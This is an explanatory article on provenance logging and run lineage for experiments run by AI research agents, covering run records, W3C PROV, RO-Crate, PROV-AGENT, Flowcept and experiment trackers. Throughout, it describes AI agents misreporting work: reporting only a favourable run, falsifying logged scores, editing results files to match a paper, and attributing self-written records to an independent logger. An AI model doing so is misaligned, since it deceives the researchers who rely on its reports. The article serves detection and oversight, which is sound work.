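# Provenance logging and run lineage for experiments carried out by AI research agents

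## What a run record is and what an AI research agent changes

Provenance logging means recording what went into each computer experiment and what came out. A *run* is one execution of an experiment's code, which ends when the code finishes, crashes or is stopped by somebody. A *run record* is the stored description of that execution. *Provenance* is the wider term for any information about how data or a result came to exist. *Lineage* is the chain of links from a result back through the runs, code and data that produced it. Laboratory notebooks held this information until computational experiments grew too large for handwritten notes. *AI research agents* now carry out a growing share of those experiments. They are AI systems that choose and carry out research steps themselves and often write the paper as well.

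Suppose an AI research agent writes in a paper, "The new learning-rate schedule raised test accuracy from 81.2% to 83.0%." The paper's text doesn't show which run produced the 83.0%, whether somebody could repeat that run, or how many other runs the agent made before it wrote the sentence. Trusting the agent is a poor substitute for this information. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI research agents write 135 papers, and 114 failed an integrity check.

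### The fields of a run record

A record for the run behind the 83.0 (also imaginary) might look like this:

```
run id         0147
code           commit 3f9c2ae, no uncommitted edits
data           train.csv, SHA-256 8d41f0...
configuration  schedule=cosine, learning_rate=0.03, epochs=60
seed           42
environment    Python 3.11, PyTorch 2.7, one L40S GPU
started        2026-10-14 09:12 UTC
ended          2026-10-14 11:47 UTC
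outputs        metrics.json, SHA-256 c07b92...
exit status    0 (finished normally)
```

The commit is the identifier that a version-control system such as Git gives to a saved state of the source files. Without it, nobody can notice that the published code differs from the code that ran, for instance if the AI research agent fixed a bug after the run and left the old number in the paper. A commit does not cover edits not yet saved in version control, so Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopTitan*, also store the state of the working files. Their project, a study of language-model architectures by researchers and AI research agents together, is unusually strict in that it creates the record before the run obtains its processors and then freezes the run's parameters.

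Without a record of each run's configuration, readers can miss unfair comparisons. Two runs that supposedly differ only in the schedule may also differ in the learning rate. The record should include the resolved configuration, meaning the values the program used after every default and override took effect. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) describes an AI research agent that kept editing the batch size in a training script. The edits could not change the result because a fast mode took that value from elsewhere. Somebody reading only the script would have reported a batch size that the run never used.

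A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and reusing it reproduces the same sequence. If a run record omits the seed, a paper can present the luckiest of ten seeds, or count one seed twice as two independent runs, without readers noticing. The auditing system in *Actions with Receipts* (2026) gives every seed its own folder and reports any extra seed as an extra run. Recording one seed may not be enough. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) describes 17 launches of a benchmark for AI agents that recorded the language-model server's seed but not a second seed, internal to Python, that the benchmark's software also used. Fixing the server's seed therefore did not guarantee the same sequence of actions.

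The environment is the software versions, operating system and hardware. If the record omits it, a researcher cannot tell why a rerun fails or gives a different number. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Samuel and Mietchen of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks whose listed software could still be installed. Of these, 1,203 ran without error and 879 gave the original result. Missing libraries were the most common cause of failure. When an experiment calls a hosted language model, the provider may also change the model without changing its name. The software in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) therefore records both the model the researcher requested and the one the provider reports.

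Start and end times expose errors about how long a run lasted and the order in which things happened. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one AI research agent submitted about 150 training jobs, of which about 130 lasted five minutes or more. Some of the others failed within seconds because of a faulty set-up, and a final accuracy attributed to one of those would clearly be wrong. Times also show whether a prediction came before the result. Tian and colleagues published the predictions for one of their studies at 10:28 UTC and had its eight runs going by 13:42. Without those times, readers couldn't distinguish a real prediction from one written after seeing the result.

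The exit status is a code that a program returns when it ends, by convention zero if it succeeded. If the record lacks it, the score of a run that failed two-thirds of the way through can be mistaken for that of a finished run. Worse, many systems record nothing for a failed run. Wong deliberately set up a log that recorded only successful trials, and 43 of 50 trials left no entry. All 30 trials in one of the two series failed, so its log looked the same as if the series had never been started. Wong chose the two series to span different failure rates, so 43 in 50 does not estimate the typical loss. The direction of the error is still predictable. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) points out that an AI system can seem to perform better simply because its difficult runs have disappeared. The remedy is to open the record before the run begins. Wong's full system writes a marker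 file first, and if a crash leaves the marker behind, the next session has to record the failure before it can start anything new.

### Hashes, and why a file name is not enough

The data and output fields in the example contain hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, usually with SHA-256. In practice, changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so if the hash in the record matches that of the file on disk, the contents are the same as when the hash was recorded.

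A file name offers no such assurance, because anyone can put new contents under an old name. Brueckner and colleagues describe the typical accident, in which an AI research agent fixes a bug and redraws a figure under the same name, while an earlier notebook entry that cites the figure still describes the old version. They also don't accept size or modification time as proof that a file is unchanged, because an edit can leave the size the same and copying a file can change its date without changing its contents. For a dataset, the hash identifies a *data snapshot*, the fixed version that existed when the run used it. Without a hash, a test set can be corrected between two runs without anyone noticing, and the table will compare scores on different examples.

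In Wong's experiments, file hashes revealed an error that the file names did not. Wong set out to compare AI research agents with and without a memory of earlier trials, and every series of trials was supposed to start from the same training script. The system stored a hash of the editable files before each trial. In one set of 15 series, the first hashes differed because the reset had failed and some series had started from a script that others had already changed, although the file was always called `train.py`. Wong reran all 15. In a smaller set, only one of three replicates showed the predicted ordering, and it had the same fault, with each series starting from the final script of the one before.

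Wong also reports complete provenance for all 1,445 trials of the main study, meaning that each trial has identifiers for its proposal, patch, run, metric and decision. Those five identifiers are hashes of the trial's name, so they exist even if the trial failed before producing a patch. Wong acknowledges that this design guarantees the 100% figure. Detecting a change to a patch requires the separate hash of its contents.

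### The lineage of a small table

Suppose the imaginary paper has a table with two rows, 81.2 for the old schedule and 83.0 for the new one. The table's lineage is a graph. One arrow leads back from the table to the script that laid it out, and two more lead from the script to the metrics files from runs 0139 and 0147. Each run has its own configuration, and both lead back to the same commit and data snapshot. With three seeds per row, there would be six runs, and a step between the runs and the table would compute the averages.

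The last link, from a results file to the number in the paper, tends to be the weakest. If the AI research agent types 83.0 into the table by hand, no recorded link connects the number to a file. It may be a *wrong-source number*, one that exists in the files but belongs to another experiment, metric or run, such as a validation accuracy reported as test accuracy. Run identifiers help with the earlier links. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two language models, describes giving every run a unique identifier so that staff can trace each saved model and evaluation score back to its training run. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) addresses the last link. It argues that a log of prompts, tool calls and timestamps is necessary but insufficient, and that the record must also tie each claim to its evidence.

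Researchers can also follow the graph's arrows forward. *Provenance for Computational Tasks* (Freire, Koop and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a medical scanner that turns out to be defective. By following the arrows forward from its images, researchers can find every result that depends on them and discount it. The W3C PROV standard supplies a common vocabulary for such graphs. But tracing back from the table cannot answer the third question about the 83.0, because a run that the AI research agent made and then ignored has no arrow to the table. The only way to find such a run is to look through the full collection of run records.

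### What somebody planned and what ran

Freire and colleagues distinguish *prospective* provenance, the specification of a task, from *retrospective* provenance, the log of the steps a computer executed, with information about the environment. The example configuration sets 60 epochs (passes through the training data), which is prospective provenance. If the run stopped after 41, only the retrospective record would show it. Software can capture retrospective provenance, such as which process ran and for how long, without a specification of the task.

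Tian and colleagues use a written specification for every study, which names the models to compare and the settings they must share. A program then checks each run against the specification, using the configuration, commit and hashes that the run recorded, never an AI research agent's report. It lists undeclared differences, runs that match no planned model, and planned models that have no run. The program does not enforce the specification, so the AI research agents are responsible for stopping an offending run, under written rules.

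Published code mostly describes how to run an experiment rather than what happened in a particular run, and readers get code more often than run records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with code and 38% with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### What changes when an AI research agent does the work

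AI research agents increase the number of runs. Wong's 1,445 trials took two weeks. Tian and colleagues accumulated 482 run records in 36 days, 31 of them for failed or killed runs, and the system in *Athanor* (2026) lets an agent keep several experiments going at once. When runs take little effort, it is easier to practise *selective reporting*, which means reporting favourable runs and leaving out the others without saying so. Under one training method, Tian and colleagues measured a standard deviation between identical runs of 1.31 thousandths of a bit per byte, their unit of test loss. If the results are normally distributed, the best of twenty such runs will on average look roughly 2.4 thousandths better than a typical one with no improvement in the model, compared with the 6.3 thousandths gained from their whole architecture recipe.

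An AI research agent also decides its next step as it goes, so there may be no complete plan to compare the runs with. In Safdar and Saadeldin's experiment, the agent read its research log, proposed one change, wrote down the reason, submitted the job, and then recorded the result. It committed each change that improved on the best score so far and reverted the others, so readers have to rely on the agent's description of a rejected idea in the log instead of the code.

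That log is a *declared record*, one that the researcher or the AI research agent chose to write. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) gives a typical instruction for producing one, which tells the AI research agent to list its completed work, its decisions and the files it has edited. An *observed record* comes from separate software that monitors what the program or the AI research agent does. In Athanor, for example, the surrounding system runs the jobs and adds a line to its journal for every request it accepts and every change of state. Many observed records are *trace logs*, which list actions, tool calls and outputs step by step.

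A single run record often contains both observed and declared entries, such as an exit status that the operating system supplied and a label that the AI research agent chose. The log in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) includes every attempt, even the crashes, but the AI research agent itself judged each one. Banning deletion does not turn a declared record into an observed one. The AI research agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) keeps its records under version control and can only add to them, which protects entries from later revision but does not address entries that were false when written.

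Brueckner and colleagues go further and claim that "a record the agent could author would not be evidence about the agent". This seems too strong for honest errors. If an AI research agent logs 80.3 and then writes 83.0 in the paper, a reader can catch the error by checking the log. The log doesn't help if the agent misreads a result and puts the same wrong number in both places, or if it deliberately falsifies both. An observed record is more reliable in both cases, as long as the run took place where the software could record it.

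### Provenance, reproducibility and soundness

An experiment is reproducible if somebody can repeat it and get the same result. Reproducibility can exist without provenance. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, observe that conference volunteers who test submitted code learn whether it can produce results, but not whether it produced the numbers in the paper. An author could submit working code and report figures from a different, more favourable run. Provenance can also exist without reproducibility. If a complete run record names a hosted model that the provider has since withdrawn, readers can trace the number to its run but can't repeat the run.

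A reproducible run is not necessarily scientifically sound. Keita and Homan cite a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found data leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Leakage means that information from the test data reached the model during training, which inflates the score. A dataset with leakage still has a valid hash, and a rerun will reproduce the inflated score.

In an example from their own records, Tian and colleagues predicted that a change called residual scaling would lower their standard model's test loss by more than 2 units. With seed 42 the loss fell by 4.0, which confirmed the registered prediction. Over three seeds the average drop was 1.4, and they treat anything below 2.1 as noise for that comparison. The commits, configurations and hashes of the seed-42 runs were all in order, but only the runs with two more seeds showed that the effect might be noise.

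## W3C PROV and its extension to AI agents

Two laboratories can misread each other's lineage graphs if one draws arrows from data to results and the other from results to data. On 30 April 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a shared vocabulary for such graphs. Dublin Core, an organisation for metadata standards, counts twelve documents in the PROV family. The central one, *PROV-DM* (2013), defines the terms. They apply to any subject, from web pages to second-hand cars, so PROV has no specific terms for seeds, prompts or test scores.

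### Entities, activities and PROV agents

An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a dataset or a table in a paper. An *activity*, such as a run, takes place over a period of time and acts on or with entities. A *PROV agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity's existence or for another PROV agent's activity. People, organisations and running software can all be PROV agents, so an AI agent and the researcher who set it to work both count.

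Because a PROV entity has "fixed aspects", if an AI agent edits `train.py` between two runs, the two versions should be two entities with different identifiers, even though the file name stays the same. Putting part of the file's hash in the identifier is one way to do this.

Six relations do most of the work:

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `used(a, e)` | Activity a began to use entity e |
| `wasGeneratedBy(e, a)` | Activity a finished producing entity e |
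| `wasDerivedFrom(e2, e1)` | Entity e2 is a transformation or update of e1, or a new thing built from it |
| `wasAssociatedWith(a, ag)` | PROV agent ag had some responsibility for activity a |
| `wasAttributedTo(e, ag)` | PROV agent ag bears some responsibility for entity e |
| `actedOnBehalfOf(ag2, ag1)` | PROV agent ag2 acted as a delegate of ag1, who keeps some responsibility |

PROV's relation names are in the past tense because PROV describes what happened. A plan can still be recorded as an entity, and `wasAssociatedWith` can take it as a third argument. A record can therefore contain both the configuration that specified 60 epochs and the run that stopped after 41.

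Derivation is the least definite of these relations. In a W3C example, an artist mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint and generated the picture, but the picture does not derive from the paint. PROV includes no test for when a derivation exists, so whoever writes the record has to decide. Delegation is also loosely defined. In another example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for the university, and the record does not specify how much responsibility each of them bears. The same would be true of an AI agent that acts for a researcher.

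### Two runs and one reported score

Suppose the AI agent from the earlier example trained its model twice with the new learning-rate schedule. Run 0147, with seed 42, scored 83.0. Run 0148, with seed 43, scored 81.4, barely above the old schedule's 81.2. The AI agent opened both results files but put only the 83.0 in its table. The record below is one possible way to describe this in PROV-N, a notation W3C designed for human readers. Names beginning with `ex:` are invented for the example, and a dash marks an omitted optional item.

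```
agent(ex:researcher, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(ex:ai-agent, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:ai-agent, ex:researcher)

entity(ex:code-3f9c2ae)
entity(ex:data-8d41f0)
entity(ex:config-seed42)
entity(ex:config-seed43)

activity(ex:run-0147, 2026-10-14T09:12:00Z, 2026-10-14T11:47:00Z,
         [prov:type='ex:TrainingRun'])
used(ex:run-0147, ex:code-3f9c2ae, -)
used(ex:run-0147, ex:data-8d41f0, -)
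used(ex:run-0147, ex:config-seed42, -)
entity(ex:metrics-0147, [ex:accuracy="83.0"])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:metrics-0147, ex:run-0147, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:run-0147, ex:ai-agent, -)

activity(ex:run-0148, 2026-10-14T11:50:00Z, 2026-10-14T14:26:00Z,
         [prov:type='ex:TrainingRun'])
used(ex:run-0148, ex:code-3f9c2ae, -)
used(ex:run-0148, ex:data-8d41f0, -)
used(ex:run-0148, ex:config-seed43, -)
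entity(ex:metrics-0148, [ex:accuracy="81.4"])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:metrics-0148, ex:run-0148, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:run-0148, ex:ai-agent, -)

activity(ex:write-table)
used(ex:write-table, ex:metrics-0147, -)
used(ex:write-table, ex:metrics-0148, -)
entity(ex:table)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:table, ex:write-table, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:table, ex:metrics-0147)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:write-table, ex:ai-agent, -)
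wasAttributedTo(ex:table, ex:ai-agent)
```

To find the run behind the table, a query follows derivation back from the table to a file, and then generation from the file to a run. PROV-O, another document in the family, gives these statements a form that people can search with SPARQL, a query language for graphs:

```
SELECT ?run WHERE {
  ex:table prov:wasDerivedFrom+ ?file .
  ?file prov:wasGeneratedBy ?run .
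  ?run a ex:TrainingRun .
}
```

The answer is `ex:run-0147`. The plus sign means "one or more steps". The plus sign makes no difference in this example, but a real table often derives from a file of averages, which derives from several metrics files. Derivation is not transitive under the rules in *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013). Software that applies these rules won't add a direct link from the table to the metrics files, so the query has to follow the whole chain.

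The second query asks for training runs from which the table does not derive:

```
SELECT ?run WHERE {
  ?run a ex:TrainingRun .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ex:table prov:wasDerivedFrom+ ?file .
    ?file prov:wasGeneratedBy ?run .
  }
}
```

The answer is `ex:run-0148`. A crashed run with no metrics file would also appear in the list if it had been recorded as an activity.

A query that followed `used` instead of `wasDerivedFrom` would have wrongly returned both runs as sources of the table, because the writing activity used both metrics files. Together, the two relations indicate that the AI agent opened the file with the lower score but took nothing from it, which makes it less likely that the agent had lost track of run 0148.

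### What makes a record invalid

Software can check a PROV record for contradictions. Moreau, Huynh and Michaelides describe ProvValidator, an online service that does this. The standard recommends this check but doesn't require it.

Uniqueness rules require each identifier to have one consistent description, so the software merges all statements about the same thing and rejects the record if they conflict. Two statements about run 0147 can be merged if one gives only its start time and the other only its end time, but the record is invalid if they give different start times. This could happen when an AI agent restarts a crashed run under its old identifier. An identifier also can't name both an activity and an entity, so the record is invalid if `ex:run-0147` refers both to the run and to the folder with its outputs.

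Other rules concern order. An activity can't use an entity before it has been generated, and it can't use or generate anything before it starts or after it ends. A derived entity must come strictly later than its original. The software builds a graph of these "earlier than" links and rejects the record if it finds a loop that contains a strict one. Suppose the AI agent changes a results file to match a number in its paper's table, and the record has one identifier for both versions of the file. The table derives from the file and the file derives from the table, so each must be older than the other, and the software rejects the record. With separate identifiers for the two versions, the record would be valid and would show that the second version came from the table.

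These checks miss some errors. De Nies excludes clock times from the ordering rules because computers' clocks may disagree, so a metrics file with a time stamp an hour before its run began passes, although software may flag it as suspicious. An overwritten file can also pass. If both training runs write to `metrics.json` and the record lists it as a single entity, the rules imply that two activities generated one entity at the same moment, which PROV allows. The first query would then return both runs, and the graph wouldn't show which one produced the 83.0.

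### Packaging the record with its files

The PROV record identifies the metrics files but doesn't contain them. RO-Crate (Research Object Crate) puts the files and their description in one package. *Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* defines a crate as a structured archive of all the items that contributed to a research outcome. In practice, a crate is a folder with a file called `ro-crate-metadata.json`, which lists the contents and describes how they relate. The terms in this file come mostly from Schema.org, a general vocabulary for web pages, rather than from PROV. *RO-Crate Metadata Specification 1.2* (Sefton, Ó Carragáin and colleagues, 2025) defines the current version of the format.

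*Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) extended the format to runs because workflow systems had not converged on a common way to exchange provenance. The extension, Workflow Run RO-Crate, has three profiles, or sets of rules for what a crate should contain. The simplest, Process Run Crate, describes one or more executions of a tool. Workflow Run Crate assumes that a predefined workflow coordinates the tools. Provenance Run Crate must also describe each tool execution inside the workflow as a separate action. The extension's working group lists eight implementations, including the widely used workflow systems Galaxy and Nextflow. An AI agent that decides its next step as it goes has no predefined workflow, so Process Run Crate, the least strict profile, suits it best.

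In that profile, run 0147 could look like this:

```
{ "@id": "#run-0147",
  "@type": "CreateAction",
  "instrument": {"@id": "train.py"},
  "object": [{"@id": "train.csv"}, {"@id": "config-seed42.yaml"}],
  "result": {"@id": "run-0147/metrics.json"},
  "agent": {"@id": "#researcher"},
  "endTime": "2026-10-14T11:47:00Z" }
```

The action corresponds to a PROV activity, `object` to `used`, and `result` to `wasGeneratedBy`. A second action would describe run 0148, and the folder would contain both metrics files.

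The entry conforms even though it has no start time or exit status, because both are optional. Under Workflow Run RO-Crate, software should assume that a run without a status completed successfully. This is the wrong default for AI research agents, because a failed run will be treated as successful if the agent forgets to record the failure. The profile also permits unrecorded steps between actions. `agent` should identify a person or an organisation, so the example names the researcher, and readers can't tell from this entry that an AI agent started the run. PROV handles this better, with its software agents and `actedOnBehalfOf`.

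### PROV-AGENT and Flowcept

Neither format, as described so far, explains how the AI agent came to choose the 83.0. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend PROV with classes for the things that happen inside an AI agent's work:

| Class | PROV type | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| AIAgent | PROV agent | The AI agent |
| AgentTool | Activity | One execution of a tool by the AI agent |
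| AIModelInvocation | Activity | One call to a model |
| Prompt | Entity | What the AI agent sent to the model |
| ResponseData | Entity | What the model returned |
| AIModel | Entity | The model's name, provider and settings, such as temperature |

PROV's own relations connect them. A model call *used* a prompt and a model and generated a response, which the record attributes to the AI agent. The tool execution *was informed by* the model call, which in PROV means that it used something the call produced. The same graph records ordinary steps, such as simulations, as tasks, along with where they ran and how much processor time they took.

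In the example, the activity `ex:write-table` could now be traced to a model call and its prompt. If the prompt contained both scores, the model left out the 81.4 when it wrote the table. If the prompt contained only the 83.0, the other score was dropped earlier, perhaps in a step that summarised the results. The original PROV record does not contain enough information to distinguish these cases.

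Flowcept, an open-source system from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, captures the records. A programmer adds a one-line marker, `@flowcept_agent_tool`, above the code of each tool. When the AI agent calls the tool, Flowcept stores the inputs and outputs and links the execution to the agent. The programmer also wraps the connection to the language model, and the wrapper stores every prompt and response with the model's name, provider and settings. A central service combines these records in one database while the work is still under way. The first version stores only an identifier and a name for the AI agent, although the PROV-AGENT model can also represent the versions of the agent's tools.

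This is an observed record, since the AI agent doesn't write it, but it covers only what the programmer marked. If an AI research agent writes a new script that calls the model without the wrapper, Flowcept doesn't record the call. If the marked tool is a general tool for running commands, Flowcept stores the command and what it returned, but not necessarily the files the command read. ReproZip and noWorkflow monitor the program itself, so they don't depend on such markers.

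Souza and colleagues tried the system on a metal 3D printing workflow. Sensors at the printer collect data on each layer ("edge" computing, meaning computing done near the source of the data). A physics model on a supercomputer predicts the effects of different control settings for the next layers, and another program scores them. An AI agent then sends the scores to GPT-4o, a language model in the cloud, and picks a setting. Each decision affects the next, so one bad choice can affect every later layer, and a print can have thousands of layers.

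They used the resulting graph for five queries:

- the complete lineage of a decision, back to the first sensor data
- the decision for layer 2, with the scores available and the reasoning
- the prompt and response behind a surprising decision
- the later steps that a decision influenced
- the origin of an error and everything it reached

Users can ask a chat program these questions in plain English, and it searches the database for answers. The answer about reasoning deserves some caution because it is text GPT-4o returned, and a model's stated reasons may differ from what determined its choice.

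Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so they ran the queries on a workflow that imitates the printing process. They showed that the graph can be used to answer such questions, but did not measure how many steps the system failed to record or how often a link was wrong. The AI agent in this test only chose among scored options at a fixed point in a loop. The system has many more chances to miss something when an AI research agent writes its own code.

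### Rebuilding the graph from a trace log

Most AI agents already leave a trace log, whether or not a programmer has added markers. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that reconstructs the provenance graph from these logs afterwards. This is difficult because the log lists steps in order of time. Two neighbouring steps may be unrelated, and a file from step 3 may not matter again until step 40.

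AgentTrails first collects identifying strings from each tool's response, such as file names, storage identifiers and web addresses. If the arguments of a later call contain one of these strings, the program adds a link. It then looks for weaker evidence, such as a number or column name that appears in both an earlier response and a later argument, and stores these matches as candidates. Finally, a language model reviews the draft graph and proposes changes. The program rejects any change that refers to a step that doesn't exist or makes a result older than its source. Exact links, candidates and the language model's changes remain distinguishable in the finished graph, so a sceptical reader can use only the exact links.

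When the AI agent has typed 83.0 into the table by hand, the program has only the weaker evidence that the same digits appeared in an earlier response. If another run or metric also produced 83.0, the program cannot be sure which one the number came from. File names can be ambiguous too, because two runs may both write `metrics.json`, leaving the program with identical strings to match.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the prototype on a physics task and on analyses of cancer data. In the physics task, the graph showed which earlier quantities went into the final frequency, and all the required steps were present. To measure accuracy, they have so far annotated ten trace logs by hand, marking 234 correct links in total. They call the first results promising and are still running a full evaluation. Until it is finished, the method seems better suited to finding places worth checking than to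 establishing where a number came from.

### Lineage that decides what to rerun

PROV-AGENT and AgentTrails both describe work without controlling it. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose *execution lineage*, in which the graph exists before the work starts and determines what the system has to do again after a change. Each step declares its inputs and may read nothing else. The system then computes an identity for each step v:

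```
k(v) = h( specification of v, hash of v's inputs, k(u) for every step u directly before v )
```

Here h is a hash function. Because each identity includes those of the preceding steps, a change anywhere upstream alters every identity that depends on it. If a step's identity is unchanged, the system reuses the stored result; otherwise it runs the step again.

This would prevent an error described earlier, in which an AI research agent fixes a bug but leaves the old number in the paper. If the bug is in the data-cleaning script, fixing it changes the identities of the cleaning step, both training runs and the table, so the system no longer accepts the old 83.0 as current. A PROV record could reveal the same problem, but somebody would have to query it.

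Rosen and Rosen used GPT-5.2 to test the idea on a memo about whether a health system should expand its telehealth services. In one task, they changed material on staff recruitment that was irrelevant to the memo, so the correct response was to leave the memo unchanged. The graph-based system did so in all three repeats. An ordinary AI agent rewrote the memo in all three repeats and added recruitment material in two of them. When told exactly what had changed, the agent added recruitment material all three times.

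The other task added a budget constraint to the criteria halfway through the chain. All the systems included the constraint in the final memo, but only the graph-based one kept the intermediate documents consistent with it. The graph-based system took 73.6 seconds, compared with 38.7 and 31.1 seconds for the two ordinary versions.

With three repeats and one memo, these figures provide little evidence of how large the advantage would be elsewhere. The design also nearly guaranteed that the graph-based system would do better, because only that system received the dependency graph and a plan of what to recompute. As Rosen and Rosen acknowledge, the system depends on the graph being correct. If the training script reads a file that its step didn't declare, a change to that file doesn't change the identity, and the system reuses an outdated result as if it were current. The system also doesn't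 prevent selective reporting. The step that writes the table can declare both metrics files as inputs and still print only the 83.0, because the system tracks whether those inputs have changed but doesn't check whether the table reports them all.

### Valid records that are incomplete or false

The PROV record above would still be valid if every statement about run 0148 were deleted, including the statement that the writing activity used the run's metrics file. The first query would give the same answer, but the second would return nothing, as it would if the AI agent had trained the model only once. PROV does not require a record to list every run, so an empty answer to the second query is reliable only to the extent that the method used to collect the records captures every run.

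False records can pass validation just as easily. If the AI agent changes the recorded accuracy from 83.0 to 85.0, the change breaks no rule, because the rules check statements against one another, not against the files. De Nies acknowledges that "valid" here means something close to logical consistency. The record of an invented experiment can be fully consistent, perhaps more so than that of a real one in which machines crashed and somebody had to restart them.

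Two systems may also use the same word for different things. Aryan and Ekaputra (2026), in *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, use PROV's terms to record a coding agent's work. Their records usefully include each command that a policy blocked, with the reason, which the other designs leave out. But they use `wasAssociatedWith` to connect each action to its run, whereas in PROV the relation connects an activity to whoever was responsible for it. A standard query for the responsible party would therefore return the run. PROV's validity rules don't catch this, because an activity can also be a PROV agent. They also record an edited file with `used`, so that relation alone doesn't show whether an action read the file or changed it.

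PROV can record where a provenance record came from by using a *bundle*, a named set of statements that is itself an entity, so other statements can describe who made it and when. A project could put declared records in a bundle attributed to the AI agent that wrote them and observed records in another attributed to Flowcept, so that the two remain distinguishable if somebody later combines them. However, the attribution is only another statement, and an AI agent with access to the file could attribute its own account to Flowcept. Preventing this requires a mechanism outside the PROV vocabulary, such as K-Veritas's signed run records, which the author cannot alter.

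## Experiment trackers: records the researcher or agent declares

An *experiment tracker* is software that collects run records during experiments, stores them and displays them side by side. Nobody has to write provenance statements by hand, but the experiment's code has to call the tracker. When an AI research agent writes that code, it decides which runs to log and most of what their records contain. Two widely used trackers are MLflow, an open-source project, and Weights & Biases, a commercial service.

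### One training run through a tracker

The code for run 0147, the imaginary run that scored 83.0, could use MLflow like this:

```
with mlflow.start_run(run_name="0147"):
    mlflow.log_params({"schedule": "cosine", "learning_rate": 0.03,
                       "epochs": 60, "seed": 42})
    mlflow.log_input(train_data, context="training")
    for epoch in range(60):
        train_one_epoch()
        mlflow.log_metric("val_accuracy", validate(), step=epoch)
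    mlflow.log_metric("test_accuracy", test())
    mlflow.log_artifact("model.pt")
```

The first line opens a record with its own identifier and start time. The later calls add the settings, a description of the training data, the accuracy after each epoch, the final score and the file with the trained model. MLflow keeps settings, metrics and times in a *backend store*, either a set of files or a database. Large files go to an *artifact store*, such as a folder or cloud storage. By default, MLflow stores everything in a local folder called `mlruns`, so an AI research agent that can write to this folder can change a logged score.

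MLflow closes a run's record when the indented block under `start_run` ends. Databricks, which created MLflow, lists five possible statuses for a run, including FINISHED, FAILED and KILLED. An error inside the block sets the status to FAILED. After a power cut, nothing updates the record, so it stays at RUNNING. Because the record opens before training starts, a crashed run normally leaves an entry, unlike in Wong's log, which records only successes. But if the agent trains first and calls `start_run` only when it has a score to log, a crash during training leaves no entry.

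For libraries such as Scikit-learn and XGBoost, a single call to `mlflow.autolog()` makes MLflow log settings, metrics and models. With PyTorch, it covers training through the Lightning library, but a hand-written loop like the one above still needs explicit logging calls.

According to Weights & Biases' *Overview*, the service automatically collects processor, GPU and network use, and everything the program prints. It saves the data in a local folder, then copies it to the company's servers or to a private one. Once the data is copied, editing the local file is no longer enough to change a recorded score.

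| Part of the run record | MLflow | Weights & Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Code logs them; automatic for some libraries | Code passes them to `wandb.init` |
| Metrics | Code logs them; automatic for some libraries | Code passes them to `run.log` |
| Dataset | Code calls `log_input` | Code logs it explicitly |
| Hardware use | Code switches it on | Automatic |
| Git commit | Automatic inside a Git folder | Automatic inside a Git folder, perhaps only with a setting on |
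| Uncommitted edits | Needs an extra feature | Needs a setting |

Settings are easy to record wrongly because the code can log one value and use another. Nous Research's *Weights And Biases*, part of the instructions supplied with an AI agent, gives an example with eight settings typed by hand, including the dataset name, though it describes the example as tracking hyperparameters "automatically". The example then reads the learning rate back from the tracker's copy. If the whole program gets its settings this way, the logged and used values can't differ. Otherwise, the record can contain a value the run never used, like the batch size in Wong's experiment.

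A run can also have more than one score that could be reported as final. Weights & Biases shows the last value logged for each metric in its overview table, but the code can replace this with the best value. Suppose run 0147 peaked at 83.6 in epoch 52 and ended at 83.0. If the AI research agent reports the peak for the new schedule and the last epoch for the old one, the comparison is unfair even though both numbers come from the right runs. A reader could see this in the full history if the code logged the metric at every epoch. `run.log` can write only to the current or next step, so the agent can't use it to revise epoch 52 later.

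### Commits and uncommitted edits

Weights & Biases' documentation is inconsistent about whether the tool records a run's git commit by default. According to the *Overview*, users must first turn on a setting called Code Saving, which also stores a list of installed packages and a *diff*, the lines that changed since the last commit. But according to *How can I save the git commit associated with my run?*, Weights & Biases collects the commit automatically. A careful user would check the first run's page for the commit instead of relying on either.

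MLflow automatically captures the commit, branch and repository address. It also has an optional versioning feature for generative-AI applications that, according to MLflow, stores uncommitted changes as a diff once the programmer switches it on. For an ordinary training script, committing before every run is simpler.

An ordinary Git diff leaves out files that nobody has added to Git, which matters for AI research agents because they create many new files. If an agent writes `train_v2.py` and runs it immediately, the record has a valid commit, but neither the commit nor the diff contains the script.

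Automatic collection can also fail without stopping the run. In *No Default logging of system tags*, ElisonSherton reported in 2024 that runs created through one of MLflow's lower-level calls logged metrics normally but lacked the automatic tags. In *Wandb not logging git commit/hash*, taochen found that Weights & Biases omitted the commit in one software environment and never learned why. Two user reports don't show how common this is, but they suggest that a program should check for the commit before anybody relies on a run.

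MLflow fills in the commit and script name for trace logs, but Databricks' *Enrich traces* explains how to override these values. An override can be legitimate, for instance when a program runs from a copy without its Git folder. However, the overridden value is declared rather than observed, so a reader needs to know whether the software detected the commit or somebody supplied it.

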